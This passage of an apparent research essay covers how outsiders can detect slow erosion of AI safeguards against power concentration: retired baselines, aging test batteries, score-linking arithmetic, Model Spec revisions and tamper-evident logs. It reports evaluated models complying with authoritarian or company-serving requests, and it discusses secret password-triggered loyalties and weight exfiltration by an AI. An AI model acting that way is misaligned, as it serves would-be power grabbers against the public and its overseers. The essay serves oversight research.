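OpenAI adds that developers can sometimes get "dedicated capacity" for a model after its shutdown, and refers them to its sales team. It does not commit to offering this to auditors. Test materials can also disappear. OpenAI scheduled its Evals platform, where customers built and ran their own tests, to close on 30 November 2026, so auditors who used it had to move their tests elsewhere.

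In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers future models that Anthropic uses heavily inside the company, which matters because someone plotting to weaken safeguards might prefer to target an internal model. Anthropic gives the loss of research on past models as one reason for keeping the weights, but it does not promise to let outsiders use them.

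Outsiders usually can't run the original baseline once its developer retires the model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* states that requests to retired models fail and that researchers lose access for comparative studies. Claude Opus 3, retired in January 2026, is an exception. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still talk to it and researchers can apply for API access, which the company intends to grant liberally. Anthropic has not committed to doing the same for other models, because the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models it serves.

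Neither company's published policy therefore gives outside auditors a right to run a retired model. Anthropic's promise at least keeps a rerun possible, since an auditor could ask the company to run a test battery on the stored weights. But the auditor would have to trust the company's report of the results, and the people the test is supposed to check include its leaders. With open models, auditors can store their own copy.

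Keeping every model forever also creates a safety risk. *On model weight preservation* describes a hypothetical model that turns out to be dangerously good at building biological weapons or at improving itself. Someone could steal the stored weights, or an AI could smuggle them out, so the company might have to break its promise and delete them. This seems right for an extreme case. The possibility of deletion is also a reason to collect a large reserve of the model's answers early, since answers to questions about coups are much less dangerous to store than the weights.

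### How a test battery ages

Even if the original model is still available, the test can stop being informative. Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five leading models in March 2026 on 138 scenarios, most of them requests to help a government or a company gain undue control over people. The scenarios have six levels of difficulty, from a direct request to a routine edit in a codebase that plainly serves an authoritarian project. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, but all five models complied almost every time at the hardest level.

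Scenarios that the original model refuses only some of the time are the most useful for detecting slow erosion, because they are the most sensitive to small changes. A test battery needs enough of them at the start to remain useful as models change. A model that refuses every direct request could lose much of its resistance before it accepts one, and a model that already accepts nearly every code edit has little resistance left to lose.

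Public test questions also end up in training data. Hall put all the scenarios online so that other researchers could build on them. Free Systems, Hall's newsletter, later reported that Anthropic was using the test both to train and to evaluate its models. Anthropic describes its own measure as inspired by Hall's test. Training on such requests may well make Claude safer, but a good score on the published scenarios is then weaker evidence of how Claude handles requests it has never seen. Hall now wants new scenarios that stay secret.

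Martorell and colleagues will add a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, to their files. Developers who want to keep the test out of training can search their data for the string. But outsiders can't search a private training set, and a paraphrase of the questions wouldn't contain the string.

Keeping questions secret is difficult too, because testing a closed model means sending them to its developer. Since June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs for 30 days under its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, even for organisations that previously had a no-retention arrangement. The stated purpose is trust and safety, and keeping the data doesn't imply training on it. Still, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified evaluation of Fable 5 because this would have exposed its private questions.

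The third problem is that people start using models for new kinds of tasks. A battery written for a chatbot in 2024 has no tasks in which an agent edits code, sends messages or controls a computer. An auditor can add some, but an old model may fail such a task because it lacks the skill. If a newer model completes the task, a score that counts only harmful outcomes will show a loss of safeguards, even if both models were equally willing to attempt it. The scoring should therefore separate refusals from failed attempts.

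### Placing old and new tests on one scale

School examiners have a similar problem. They want to compare pupils across years but can't reuse the same paper every year. They use common-item linking, in which the old and new papers share some questions. Each group's results on the shared questions show how much of the difference in total scores comes from the pupils and how much from the papers.

Suppose an auditor replaces 60 of the 100 harmful requests in a battery after the original model has been retired. The table shows how many requests each model refused.

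| Requests | Original | New model |
|---|---|---|
| 60 old ones, since dropped | 57 | – |
| 40 shared ones | 32 | 28 |
| 60 new ones | – | 30 |
| Total on its own battery | 89 | 58 |

The totals suggest a loss of 31 refusals, but the new requests may simply be harder. To adjust for this, the auditor converts each refusal rate p into log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

On the shared requests, the log-odds of refusal are ln(32/8) = 1.39 for the original model and ln(28/12) = 0.85 for the new one, a difference of 0.54. The new model refused half of the new requests, so its log-odds there are 0. If the difference is the same on those requests, the original's log-odds would be 0.54, which is a refusal rate of 63%, or about 38 of the 60. The original would then have refused about 32 + 38 = 70 requests on the new battery. By this estimate, the new model lost 12 refusals, and the other 19 come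 from the harder test.

The calculation assumes that requests within each group are equally hard, which a fuller statistical model would not need to assume. It is also no more precise than the comparison on the shared requests. With 40 shared requests, if the two models' results differ on 20% of them, the paired-test formula gives a minimum detectable drift of about 20 points. Reliably detecting the 10-point loss in this example would take about 160 shared requests.

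Linking can give badly wrong results if a developer has trained on the shared requests. Suppose the new model refuses 38 of those 40 but still only 30 of the 60 new ones. It now appears much stronger than the original, so the calculation attributes its poor result on the new requests to their difficulty. The original's estimated total falls to about 42, against 68 for the new model, so a loss appears as a gain of 26. The error grows with the amount of training on the shared requests.

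The shared requests also have to resemble the new ones. If the shared requests are all chat questions and the new ones are agent tasks, there is no reason to assume that the original's lead will hold on the agent tasks. A request that both models always refuse adds nothing to the comparison. If the developer has since reclassified a request as legitimate, both models' responses to it need to be scored by the same rule.

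Examiners usually look for shared questions that have become unexpectedly easy or hard compared with the rest, and stop using them to link test versions. This is risky when testing safeguards, because if a model has started helping with coups but otherwise behaves as before, the requests about coups will stand out. An auditor who drops them automatically would discard the evidence of that change, so someone should read each request before it is dropped.

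All this is a poor replacement for running the original on the new requests. It is best to add requests while the old model is still available, so auditors should do it as soon as they receive a retirement notice. When auditors link a series of batteries, each link adds its own error, much as each new reference does in Lonkar's scheme.

### Requests from people who already have power

In most safety tests, the requests come from an anonymous user. To test whether a developer's leaders or a government could misuse a model, the battery also needs requests that appear to come from them. For example, a request could ask the model to write an order that postpones an election indefinitely and puts the national broadcaster under a minister's control. An auditor could send the same request as an unknown user, as the minister's aide, through the system prompt of a government customer, and as a message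 from the model's developer. Because the task stays the same, the auditor can see whether apparent authority changes the answer. For Claude, the last version also tests whether it refuses such help even to Anthropic, as Askell and colleagues want.

PowerBench comes closest to this design. It contains 576 requests for help shifting power and 192 controls, which models often refuse for other reasons. In the basic version, Martorell and colleagues gave these requests to 24 models, 12 from the United States and 12 from China, and calculated average refusal rates.

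| Request | Refused |
|---|---|
| The user gains power and nobody loses any | 3.1% |
| Someone else loses power and the user gains none | 14.5% |
| The user takes power from someone else | 23.6% |
| Control | 20.3% |

Models refused requests to take power more often when more people would lose it, from 13.8% for an individual to 41.3% for a whole society. The controls showed no such trend. Models were also more reluctant when the requester was presented as an AI agent. Whether the user was a newcomer, established or already dominant had no detectable effect within any one type of request. Pooling the three types of power-shifting request showed slightly more refusals for more powerful users.

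These figures are useful as a baseline pattern but not as a pass mark, because the requests specify no harmful or illegal means and many deserve help. If an update lowered refusals of both power grabs and control requests, the model would have become more permissive in general. A drop only in refusals to help take power from a society would be the kind of change this approach is meant to catch. However, PowerBench doesn't test requests from the model's own developer, and it covers only the first answer, with reasoning switched off.

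Hall's scenarios include requests that serve AI companies. One version of GPT-5.4 wrote guidelines that gave less weight to sources critical of OpenAI, though it warned about bias. Claude Opus 4.6 added logging to software that gave worse answers to a company's critics. Grok 4 complied with half of direct requests, and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. AI judges scored the answers, and Hall had not yet checked their scores against human ratings. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax*, a less reliable source, describes a later run on 20 models in which Fable 5 refused 91% of requests and Llama 4 Maverick refused none.

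Hall used no system prompt, so none of the requests carried the authority of a company or government deploying the model. In Anthropic's audit, the investigator can write the system prompt, and the company scores how willingly Claude cooperates with coups, election tampering and political surveillance. Anthropic reused the version of the audit it had used for Mythos Preview and added 23 scenarios. Free Systems reports that Opus 4.8 improved on its predecessor.

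However, Anthropic averages that score over about 2,600 sessions on all kinds of misbehaviour. If 1% of the sessions concerned seizing power, and the model's score in each of those rose by nine points on the ten-point scale, the average would rise by only 0.09. The sessions about seizing power therefore need a separate score.

A high refusal rate can also be a bad sign. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested ten models and found that Chinese ones were substantially more likely to refuse a political request about China than the same request about a foreign or fictional country. The potential for collective action mattered more than whether a request criticised the government, and models were more likely to refuse even requests involving peaceful pro-government rallies. Someone consolidating power might want a model that won't help citizens organise.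 The battery therefore needs lawful requests from protesters, journalists and opposition parties, and the auditor should count refusals of these as a loss.

No set of tests can cover insiders completely, as Hall concedes. Insiders may already have a model without safeguards, since Anthropic's system card mentions "helpful only" versions of this kind that exist during training. Tests might also miss a model's secret loyalty if it appears only in response to a password that no auditor knows.

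### Models that keep learning

An anchored comparison assumes there is a version to test. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers models whose weights change while people use them. A chatbot that looks up notes on earlier conversations is different, because its weights stay the same. In January 2026 the researchers thought continual learning at scale was still some way off for leading models.

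They describe how refusals could erode without an attack. Users sometimes object to a refusal, for instance by explaining that they are security professionals, and many are telling the truth. A model that learns from user satisfaction could learn that people who object usually have a good reason. Over thousands of conversations, it would give way more easily, including to people who are lying.

With such a model, the result of a comparison with the previous version depends on when the developer tests. Suppose the refusal rate falls by 0.05 percentage points a day and the tolerance margin is 3 points. Daily comparisons always pass, and so do monthly ones, which each show a loss of 1.5 points. Yet the total loss after a year is about 18 points. A comparison with the original baseline reaches the margin after 60 days, however often the developer tests.

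To compare a model that keeps learning with the original, the developer can save a copy of its weights at fixed intervals, turn learning off in the copy and test it alongside the original. Testing the live model would be a mistake because it could learn from the test and get better at passing. If the model learns separately for each customer, there will be many diverging copies, and the auditor needs a sample that includes copies used by government customers.

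The Oxford researchers suggest limiting how far a model may move from its tested state, evaluating it again whenever it moves further, and keeping detailed logs of what it learned. They also suggest checking after every batch of updates whether the internal mechanisms behind refusal are still intact. Nghiem and colleagues' trait monitor is an early version of such a check. The Oxford researchers consider none of their proposals fully developed.

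## What published model specifications and their version histories reveal

An auditor who has kept the original model and every test question still needs the original rules, because they determine which answers count as correct. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish their rules, so outsiders can compare old and new versions without running a model. A model card such as Google's reports only how one release scored, so it can't replace the published rules.

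### How OpenAI's Model Spec has changed

OpenAI released the first draft of its Model Spec on 8 May 2024. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), the draft had three broad objectives, six rules and ten default behaviours, and was not exhaustive. At least seven versions have followed. One is dated 11 April 2025, and the table lists the others with the main changes OpenAI announced.

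| Date | Announced changes |
|---|---|
| 12 February 2025 | More emphasis on intellectual freedom; a list of reasons to refuse that is meant to be complete |
| 12 September 2025 | New levels of authority; rules for agents; safe completion |
| 27 October 2025 | Guidance on delusions and mania; discouraging emotional reliance on the model |
| 18 December 2025 | Principles for users under 18 |
| 18 August 2026 | Clearer principles on teenagers' relationships with the model; a section on capabilities and limits |
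| 29 October 2026 | Reorganisation around five values |

With the second version, OpenAI put the text in the public domain and opened a repository on GitHub, a site that stores files and their change history. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI said it planned to publish new versions there regularly, but it stopped promising a blog post for every update. It did not mention adding the May 2024 draft, so an auditor who wants the original as a baseline should keep a separate copy. The 2024 announcement is still online, and OpenAI has added a dated notice at the top that points to the newer text.

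OpenAI says that dozens of people have contributed text to the Spec, and that staff often reach real consensus once they have written down a trade-off precisely. Before the February 2025 release, the company ran pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules, and some of their views led to changes. With so many people involved, an executive would find it hard to delete a rule unnoticed. But in its account, OpenAI doesn't name the members of the cross-company group that approves the final text or say whether the chief executive can overrule them.

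The October 2026 rewrite is the hardest to compare with earlier versions. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* includes a part on new and retired sections, which helps, but rewording can also weaken a rule. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company dropped most of its style rules and now calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant". This renaming can make an automatic line-by-line comparison flag much of the document, so a weakened clause is easy to miss.

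Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger behind thezvi, compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. He found many passages moved or reworded, considered most of the line edits improvements, and judged the new text similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. OpenAI uses examples to show where a rule's boundary lies, so replacing a hard example with an easy one makes the rule's meaning less certain, even if its wording stays the same.

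### Three safeguards in three versions

Comparing versions for overall similarity doesn't show what happened to a particular rule, so the table follows three safeguards related to concentration of power through the first draft and OpenAI's February and October 2025 texts.

| Subject | May 2024 | February 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | The model should not promote, facilitate or engage in it | The model must not engage in it; a separate rule covers facilitating illicit behaviour | The model should operate within applicable law, consistent with the red-line principles |
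| Targeted political manipulation | Not among the six rules | Banned | Banned |
| Mass surveillance and erosion of civic participation | Not among the six rules | No red-line principles | Both covered by red-line principles |

In 2025, OpenAI softened its wording on illegal activity from "must not engage" to "should operate within applicable legal constraints", which is a less clear barrier to a plainly illegal plan. But it also placed the law below its red-line principles, a new set of commitments about human safety and human rights, so a model can refuse a lawful request that conflicts with them. This is an important improvement if a government that controls its legislature legalises mass surveillance, because a model that simply obeyed the law would then help. The system in Forethought's scenario, which is trained to follow any legal instruction, has the same weakness.

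OpenAI also changed the rule's level of authority. In the Spec, a higher-level instruction overrides a lower-level one. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, describes the February 2025 version as a five-level chain of command with specific rules for safety and performance. The top level, Platform, contained both the strictest rules and OpenAI's own system messages. A later instruction could supersede an earlier one at the same level, so the Spec, read literally, allowed OpenAI to suspend the ban on illegal activity or on political manipulation by writing a system message.

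In September 2025 OpenAI split the top level of rules in its model specification into Root and System levels. Root rules now outrank every message, including OpenAI's own. OpenAI can still override System rules through a system message, because it wanted some rules to vary with the product or the user's age. By October, the ban on political manipulation was a Root rule and the legality rule was a System rule. The ban had gained protection from OpenAI's own messages. OpenAI could override the legality rule by system message both before and after the split, though someone who compared only the labels might conclude that OpenAI had demoted it from the top level to the second.

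The central wording of the manipulation ban stayed the same, but the example answers changed. In one example, a user asks for a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. In February the ideal response was a bare refusal. By October the model was supposed to decline and then offer to draft a persuasive letter that targets nobody in particular. This fits the safe-completion approach that OpenAI announced in September.

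The red-line principles bear most directly on concentration of power. In them, OpenAI promises not to let anyone use its models, in any deployment, for mass surveillance, persecution, large-scale manipulation or eroding participation in civic processes. OpenAI doesn't mention coups or the seizure of power in these principles, although Forethought had recommended an explicit rule on coups. The principles appear in the overview, which OpenAI wrote mainly for human readers, and not among the direct instructions to the model.

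OpenAI also promises that people should be able to see the important rules behind a model's behaviour, but only in products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. It encourages API customers and organisations to follow the same principle but does not require them to. A government agency using the models through the API could therefore keep its instructions secret, and a plotter would need this kind of deployment.

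Gaps in the rules have mattered more since February 2025. OpenAI had called the first draft incomplete, but it intended the second version to cover every reason for refusing. In that version, it told the model never to refuse unless the chain of command required it. The model should now comply with a lawful request to help weaken a parliament unless the request falls under one of the listed limits.

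The release notes of September and October 2025 are a poor guide to these changes. The September note announces the new levels of authority and mentions "expanded context" in the overview and clearer language in the section on limits. Those phrases might refer to the red-line principles and the legality rule, but neither note names them. OpenAI presents the September items as highlights from a fuller changelog in the repository, but a reader who relied on the notes alone would not know that it had reworded its rule on illegal activity.

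### Claude's constitution

The form of Anthropic's rules changed more radically. *What Are The Principles Upon Which The Constitution Of Anthropic’s Claude Is Built?* (Colwell) reproduces the full set of principles from 9 May 2023, which drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and other sources. Anthropic wrote at the time that the constitution was neither final nor likely to be the best it could be, and that it expected to keep revising it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* that in January 2026 the company moved away from training Claude to follow a simple list and published a text meant to teach it how to think.

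Versions of a long explanation are harder to compare than versions of a list, where a reader can check whether a principle has disappeared. Anthropic could change what Claude does by adjusting an argument in the explanation, even if every explicit rule stayed in place. For example, the rule from Askell and colleagues against helping to concentrate power illegitimately depends on a judgment about what counts as illegitimate, so a later version could keep the rule but narrow the explanation around it. An auditor who uses the January 2026 text as a baseline should therefore preserve its reasoning as well as its rules.

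OpenAI writes the Model Spec mainly for people, while Anthropic writes the constitution mainly for Claude and uses it directly in training. Small wording changes could therefore affect Claude's behaviour in ways a human reader wouldn't predict, which is a reason to rerun the test battery after every revision.

thezvi thinks the first question to ask about any constitution is how and when it will be amended. To check whether Anthropic's constitution has weakened over time, an outsider needs every past version with its date, the changes between versions, and Anthropic's reasons for them.

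### Why a model may not follow its published rules

A model's behaviour could change even if its specification stayed the same. OpenAI gives several reasons why the two may differ. Training can lag behind a new rule, or accidentally teach something that conflicts with an old one. No training process covers every situation, and a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. Askell and colleagues also warn that Claude might not always live up to the constitution, and promise to be open about the differences, for example in Anthropic's system cards.

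OpenAI also acknowledges that its public text may omit some details, but says the text is fully consistent with the behaviour the company intends. Outsiders have to take this on trust because they can't see the internal policies. The easiest way for someone at a developer to weaken a safeguard secretly would be to leave the published rule alone and train the model differently.

Another problem is matching models to versions. In February 2025 OpenAI told its assistant to follow the version of the Spec it was trained on and to ignore earlier, later or alternative ones, unless a platform-level instruction directed otherwise. This stops a user from loosening the rules by pasting in a more permissive version. But an auditor checking whether a model breaks its rules has to know which version it was trained on. Developers could solve this by naming the version in each model card.

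### What Model Spec Evals measures

OpenAI has published a direct test of how well its models follow the Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe 596 prompts covering 225 focus areas, each a clause of the Spec that matters for behaviour. In one prompt, a developer instructs the model to reply with a single haiku whatever happens, a user then asks for three, and the compliant response is one haiku.

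GPT-5 and other models helped write the prompts and a short scoring guide for each, and at least one researcher reviewed each prompt. To check the guides, the team wrote hypothetical responses, had people label them as compliant or not, and investigated every case where the automated verdict differed from the human label. The judge model, GPT-5 Thinking, receives the Model Spec, the conversation and the scoring guide. It scores each response five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliant.

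GPT-4o complied on 72% of prompts, o3 on 80%, GPT-5 Instant on 82% and GPT-5 Thinking on 89%. The later GPT-5.3 Instant scored 84% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. GPT-5 Thinking, which scored highest, was also the judge, and model judges may give higher scores to answers like their own. OpenAI had people check the scoring guides, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

The drop from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.4 Thinking is 2 points, or about 12 prompts. If the two results came from separate sets of prompts, the standard error of the difference would be

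√[(0.89 × 0.11 + 0.87 × 0.13) / 596] ≈ 1.9 points

The 95% interval would then run from a loss of 5.7 points to a gain of 1.7. Both models answered the same prompts, so a paired comparison would be more precise, but Guo and Wolfe report only percentages. In a paired test, a 2-point drop would be statistically significant only if the models had different results on fewer than about 6% of prompts. They failed 11% and 13% of prompts, so they would have to share most of their failures. The drop may be real, but the published percentages aren't enough to confirm it. The 17-point difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking is far too large to be noise.

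The overall score is also a weak test of any single safeguard. Each focus area has fewer than three prompts on average, so a model that failed one area completely would lose only about 0.4 points. It could start writing targeted political manipulation on request and still score 87%. Guo and Wolfe call the battery low-resolution. They note that it uses simple everyday situations without deliberate tricks, and that OpenAI has more detailed tests for particular risks.

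They also plan to change the prompts as the Spec changes. This keeps the tests relevant to the current rules, but anyone who wants to compare results against a fixed baseline will have to preserve the March 2026 prompts, scoring guides and judge.

### Old and new models under old and new rules

All six models were scored under the same recent rules, some of which OpenAI wrote after training the older models. OpenAI expects this to explain part of the improvement. It made the same point in February 2025, when it reported that its models followed the Spec much better than its best system from the previous May. It attributed most of that gain to better training. OpenAI may be right both times, but neither post includes scores under older rules, which would show how much of the gain came from the change in rules.

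A two-by-two table shows what is missing. The right-hand column uses the real scores of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Thinking. The left-hand column is invented.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90% | 72% |
| New model | 74% | 87% |

Under the new rules, the new model is 15 points better. Under the old rules, it is 16 points worse. Someone who compared the scores that the developer reported at each release would see neither change, because each model scored well under the rules of its own time, 90% and then 87%. That small difference of −3 points is the sum of two large ones:

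87 − 90 = (74 − 90) + (87 − 74) = −16 + 13

The first bracket is the change in behaviour, measured by the original rules. The second is the effect of judging the same new model by different rules.

A harmless history could produce the same right-hand column. Suppose the old model had scored 75% under the old rules and the new model 86%. The new model would then score 11 points higher than the old one under the old rules and 15 points higher under the new rules. OpenAI's published scores fit either history. The harmless one seems more likely for the Spec as a whole, since much of it concerns accuracy, clarity and following instructions, where newer models have improved. That assumption is less safe for a particular safeguard, so a developer should fill in the table for each important category.

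The old model's score under the old rules is the original baseline. Measuring how far behaviour has moved from it requires scoring the new model under those same rules. Developers have little reason to do this, because they no longer want the new model to follow the old rules.

The missing cell also takes little work to fill. A developer needs the new model, the old text and the old scoring guides, but doesn't have to keep a retired model running. The developer can fill in the old model's row later by rescoring that model's stored answers.

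The same judge should score all four cells, which may soon be a problem for Model Spec Evals because its original judge, GPT-5, is about to leave OpenAI's API. Outsiders who lose access to GPT-5 will have to rescore everything with another judge. Outsiders can attempt an early version of the comparison because OpenAI publicly released the February 2025 text and a set of evaluation prompts.

In the table's invented example, the old model's score falls by 18 points when only the rules change, so the verdict must have changed on at least 18% of its answers, or at least 107 in a battery of 596 prompts. If a developer published the affected prompts with both verdicts, a reader could see within a day what the new rules permit.

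### Telling legitimate revision from erosion

Both companies have good reasons to keep revising. The 2024 draft of OpenAI's Model Spec told models not to try to change anyone's mind by default. If a user insisted that the Earth is flat, the ideal response was to say that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs, and contradicting the user was an error. OpenAI asked for comments on that principle in particular, and by February 2025 it wanted models to give critical feedback where appropriate. An auditor who treated the 2024 text as permanently correct would penalise later models for being more honest.

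Other rules become obsolete. OpenAI once advised models to show their working before answering hard calculations, but newer models learn to do this in training. New products such as agents also need rules that nobody needed in 2024. OpenAI therefore wants the Spec to be revisable without becoming an "unstable moving target". OpenAI compares the Spec to a constitution that needs case law to settle unforeseen cases, and argues that publishing the rules constrains change because any change has to be explicit.

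That argument is sound but incomplete, because a public change can still go unnoticed, as the rewording of the legality rule did in the release notes. OpenAI may also resolve a conflict between a model and the Spec by rewriting the rule, so that behavior that violated the Spec now complies with it. Over several versions, such edits could remove a safeguard, so the current rules need to be compared with the originals.

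The two-by-two table can help separate erosion from revision. On prompts where the old and new rules agree about the right answer, a revision can't explain a decline. If the decline is larger than the noise, the safeguard has weakened by the developer's own current standard. On prompts where the rules disagree, the new model may be doing what the developer now wants, and the question is then whether the new rule is a good one.

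A revision of that kind is legitimate if the developer openly states what it now permits and why, and gives people a real chance to object. OpenAI's change to its rules on sexual content, which it made openly, comes close. The 2024 draft had a rule against responding with content that is not safe for work. In February 2025 OpenAI allowed erotica and gore in some contexts, such as creative or historical writing, and explained that many users and developers had asked for a "grown-up mode". It also said it was considering going further, and kept an absolute ban on sexual content involving minors.

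An open revision process gives weaker protection to rules against seizing power. The change on sexual content mainly affected users, who had asked for it. But a rule that stops a developer's leaders from misusing a model restricts the people who run the revision process, and they can find a respectable reason to relax it. For such rules, the developer should give longer notice and have outsiders review the scores under the old text before the new text takes effect.

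OpenAI usually writes the Spec for behaviour up to three months ahead, so a relaxed rule should normally appear before refusals fall. If tests show refusals falling in June and the rule changes in August, the model changed first. There may be an honest explanation, such as staff noticing an accidental change and deciding they preferred it, but OpenAI should record that as the reason. Outsiders can check this order only if the dates and old texts are genuine, so they should keep their own copies of both.

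## How a tamper-evident log works and what it can prove

With a tamper-evident log, an outsider can keep one short code instead of storing private copies of all the old rules and dates. When a private copy disagrees with the developer's current page, the public has to decide whom to believe. But the developer has signed the code, so the developer can't later claim that the outsider made it up.

### Fingerprints of files

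A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, called a hash or fingerprint. The widely used SHA-256 produces a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a hash that looks unrelated. Nobody knows a feasible way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

This makes a hash a commitment, as *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) explains. If a developer hands over the hash of its model specification today, it can't later pass off a different text as the original.

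A hash shows whether two files differ, but not by how much. *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (2026) describes an experiment with ten successive versions of a small model. The researchers built a hash chain by computing each version's hash from its weights, its latest training data and the previous hash. When they shifted the third version's weights by 0.01, all eight hashes from the third to the tenth changed. Removing every safeguard from that version would also have changed all eight, so hashes can identify a version, but measuring its behavior requires tests.

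### Rewriting entry three

Suppose the developer in the toy example logs the original model and its first seven updates, making eight entries. Entry 3 covers the second update, after which the model refused 94 of 100 harmful requests, four fewer than the original. The entry records that the anchored comparison failed and that the chief executive approved the release anyway.

The log combines the hashes of the entries in pairs, in a structure called a Merkle tree. Write H for the hash function and h(1–2) for the hash that covers entries 1 and 2:

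- h(1) = H(entry 1), and so on up to h(8)
- h(1–2) = H(h(1), h(2)), and likewise h(3–4), h(5–6) and h(7–8)
- h(1–4) = H(h(1–2), h(3–4)), and likewise h(5–8)
- root = H(h(1–4), h(5–8))

The developer signs and publishes the root. If a journalist wants to check that entry 3 is in the log, the developer sends the entry and three hashes: h(4), h(1–2) and h(5–8). The journalist then calculates:

1. h(3) = H(entry 3)
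2. h(3–4) = H(h(3), h(4))
3. h(1–4) = H(h(1–2), h(3–4))
4. root = H(h(1–4), h(5–8))

If the result equals the published root, the entry is in the log. This is called an inclusion proof. Doubling the number of entries in the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a log with a million entries needs about 20 hashes.

Two years later, someone at the company replaces the chief executive's name in entry 3 with that of an engineer who has left. That changes h(3), and therefore h(3–4), h(1–4) and the root, but not the other 11 hashes. If the developer publishes the new root, the altered log will look consistent to anyone seeing it for the first time. But an outsider who kept the old root will find that the new entry 3 doesn't produce it. To make the new entry match the old root, the developer would need two different inputs with the same hash.

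The old root proves that something changed, but it can't show the entry's original text. An outsider who also kept the eight entry hashes, 256 bytes in total, can tell that entry 3 was altered. Recovering the chief executive's name requires a copy of the original entry.

The outsider doesn't have to suspect entry 3 in particular. Suppose the log has grown to 12 entries. Its root is then

root₁₂ = H(root₈, h(9–12))

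Anyone holding the eight-entry root can ask for h(9–12), do this one calculation and compare the result with the new root. A match proves that the longer log begins with the same eight entries. If entry 3 has changed, the developer cannot find a value of h(9–12) that gives a match. Other sizes take a few more hashes. For example, going from 7 entries to 13 takes six.

All of this depends on an outsider holding an earlier root. In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) edited, reordered, deleted or inserted entries in a hash-chained record in 2,000 trials, and the software detected every change. But Nakrani concedes that someone who controls the storage could alter an entry and recompute the whole chain. Preventing this requires keeping the latest hash somewhere that person can't reach.

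### Stopping a developer from keeping two logs

A developer could keep two logs from the start and never have to rewrite either. In this attack, called a split view, regulators see the entry that names the chief executive, and everyone else sees the one that names the engineer. Each group's checks succeed because each log is internally consistent.

A developer who shows two groups different versions of the log has to maintain both versions forever. IETF's *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026), a draft internet standard for a related kind of log, calls such a fork permanent and easily detectable. But people detect it only if members of the two groups compare roots. Two conflicting roots signed by the developer are strong evidence of deception.

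A witness is an outside service that routinely compares a log's new root with the last one it signed. It signs the new root only if the log has kept all its earlier entries unchanged and added any new ones at the end. It costs little to run because it needs to store only the latest root. The specification *tlog cosignature* has users check for signatures from a minimum number of witnesses, called a quorum, before they trust an inclusion proof.

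The size of the quorum matters. If a log needs q signatures from N witnesses, two conflicting roots need q signatures each. The number of witnesses who must have signed both is at least

2q − N

An honest witness never signs two conflicting versions of a log. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda sets up a small public log that requires signatures from two of three witnesses, so a split view would need only one dishonest witness. Valsorda's organisation, Geomys, runs both the log and one of the witnesses. In principle, Geomys could sign both versions and get the second signature for each from a different outside witness. That is acceptable for a demonstration, but an AI developer's own witness should not count towards the quorum. If the log required signatures from four of five outside witnesses, at least three would have to sign both versions to create a split view.

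The witnesses also need to be independent of one another. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 small witness devices held by trusted custodians, but TrustFabric, a team at Google, backs all of them, so they shouldn't form the whole quorum for a log of Gemini's safeguards. Universities, rival developers and foreign regulators could run other witnesses.

Witness signatures also include the time, which makes backdating harder. Valsorda's log publishes a newly signed root at least once a day, even if nothing has changed. If a developer adds an entry in August and dates it March, the roots that witnesses signed between March and August will not cover it. The timestamps therefore help show whether a rule changed before or after the model's behaviour did.

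### Web pages, repositories and archives

A developer can edit an ordinary web page without leaving a trace. A repository, such as the one for OpenAI's Model Spec, is considerably better. Git, the software behind GitHub, keeps earlier versions and uses hashes to link each version to the ones before it, so anyone who downloaded the history can detect a rewrite by comparing their copy with the public version.

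The owner of a Git repository can replace its whole history, and a new visitor will see only the replacement. Git doesn't require a quorum of witnesses to sign each version, and the dates come from the author's computer. A person checking an update also has to download all the new records, whereas with a Merkle tree log they would need only a few hashes.

Independent archives preserve a document's original words, which a hash cannot do. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) used the Internet Archive to reconstruct how AI companies' documentation had looked twelve, six, three and one months earlier. An archive also supplies a date that the company didn't choose. However, it saves a page only occasionally, so it could miss a rule that the company relaxed on Monday and restored on Thursday.

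A developer can combine the log with archives by depositing the full text with several of them whenever it adds an entry. A reader can then compare any copy's hash with the one in the log. The reader doesn't need to trust the archive, because an altered copy wouldn't match.

Keeping full copies of entries also protects a log against advances in code-breaking. SHA-1, a hash function considered sound in 1995, was broken by 2017. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the company's AI had significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and improved an attack on a shortened version of AES, a standard cipher. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, judged that the AES attack posed no threat to the full cipher. Neither result affected systems in use or concerned SHA-256, but a log of safeguards may have to last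 for decades. Its operator should be ready to hash every old entry again with a newer function, which requires the full entries, and get witnesses to sign the result before the old function fails.

### What to record when a safeguard changes

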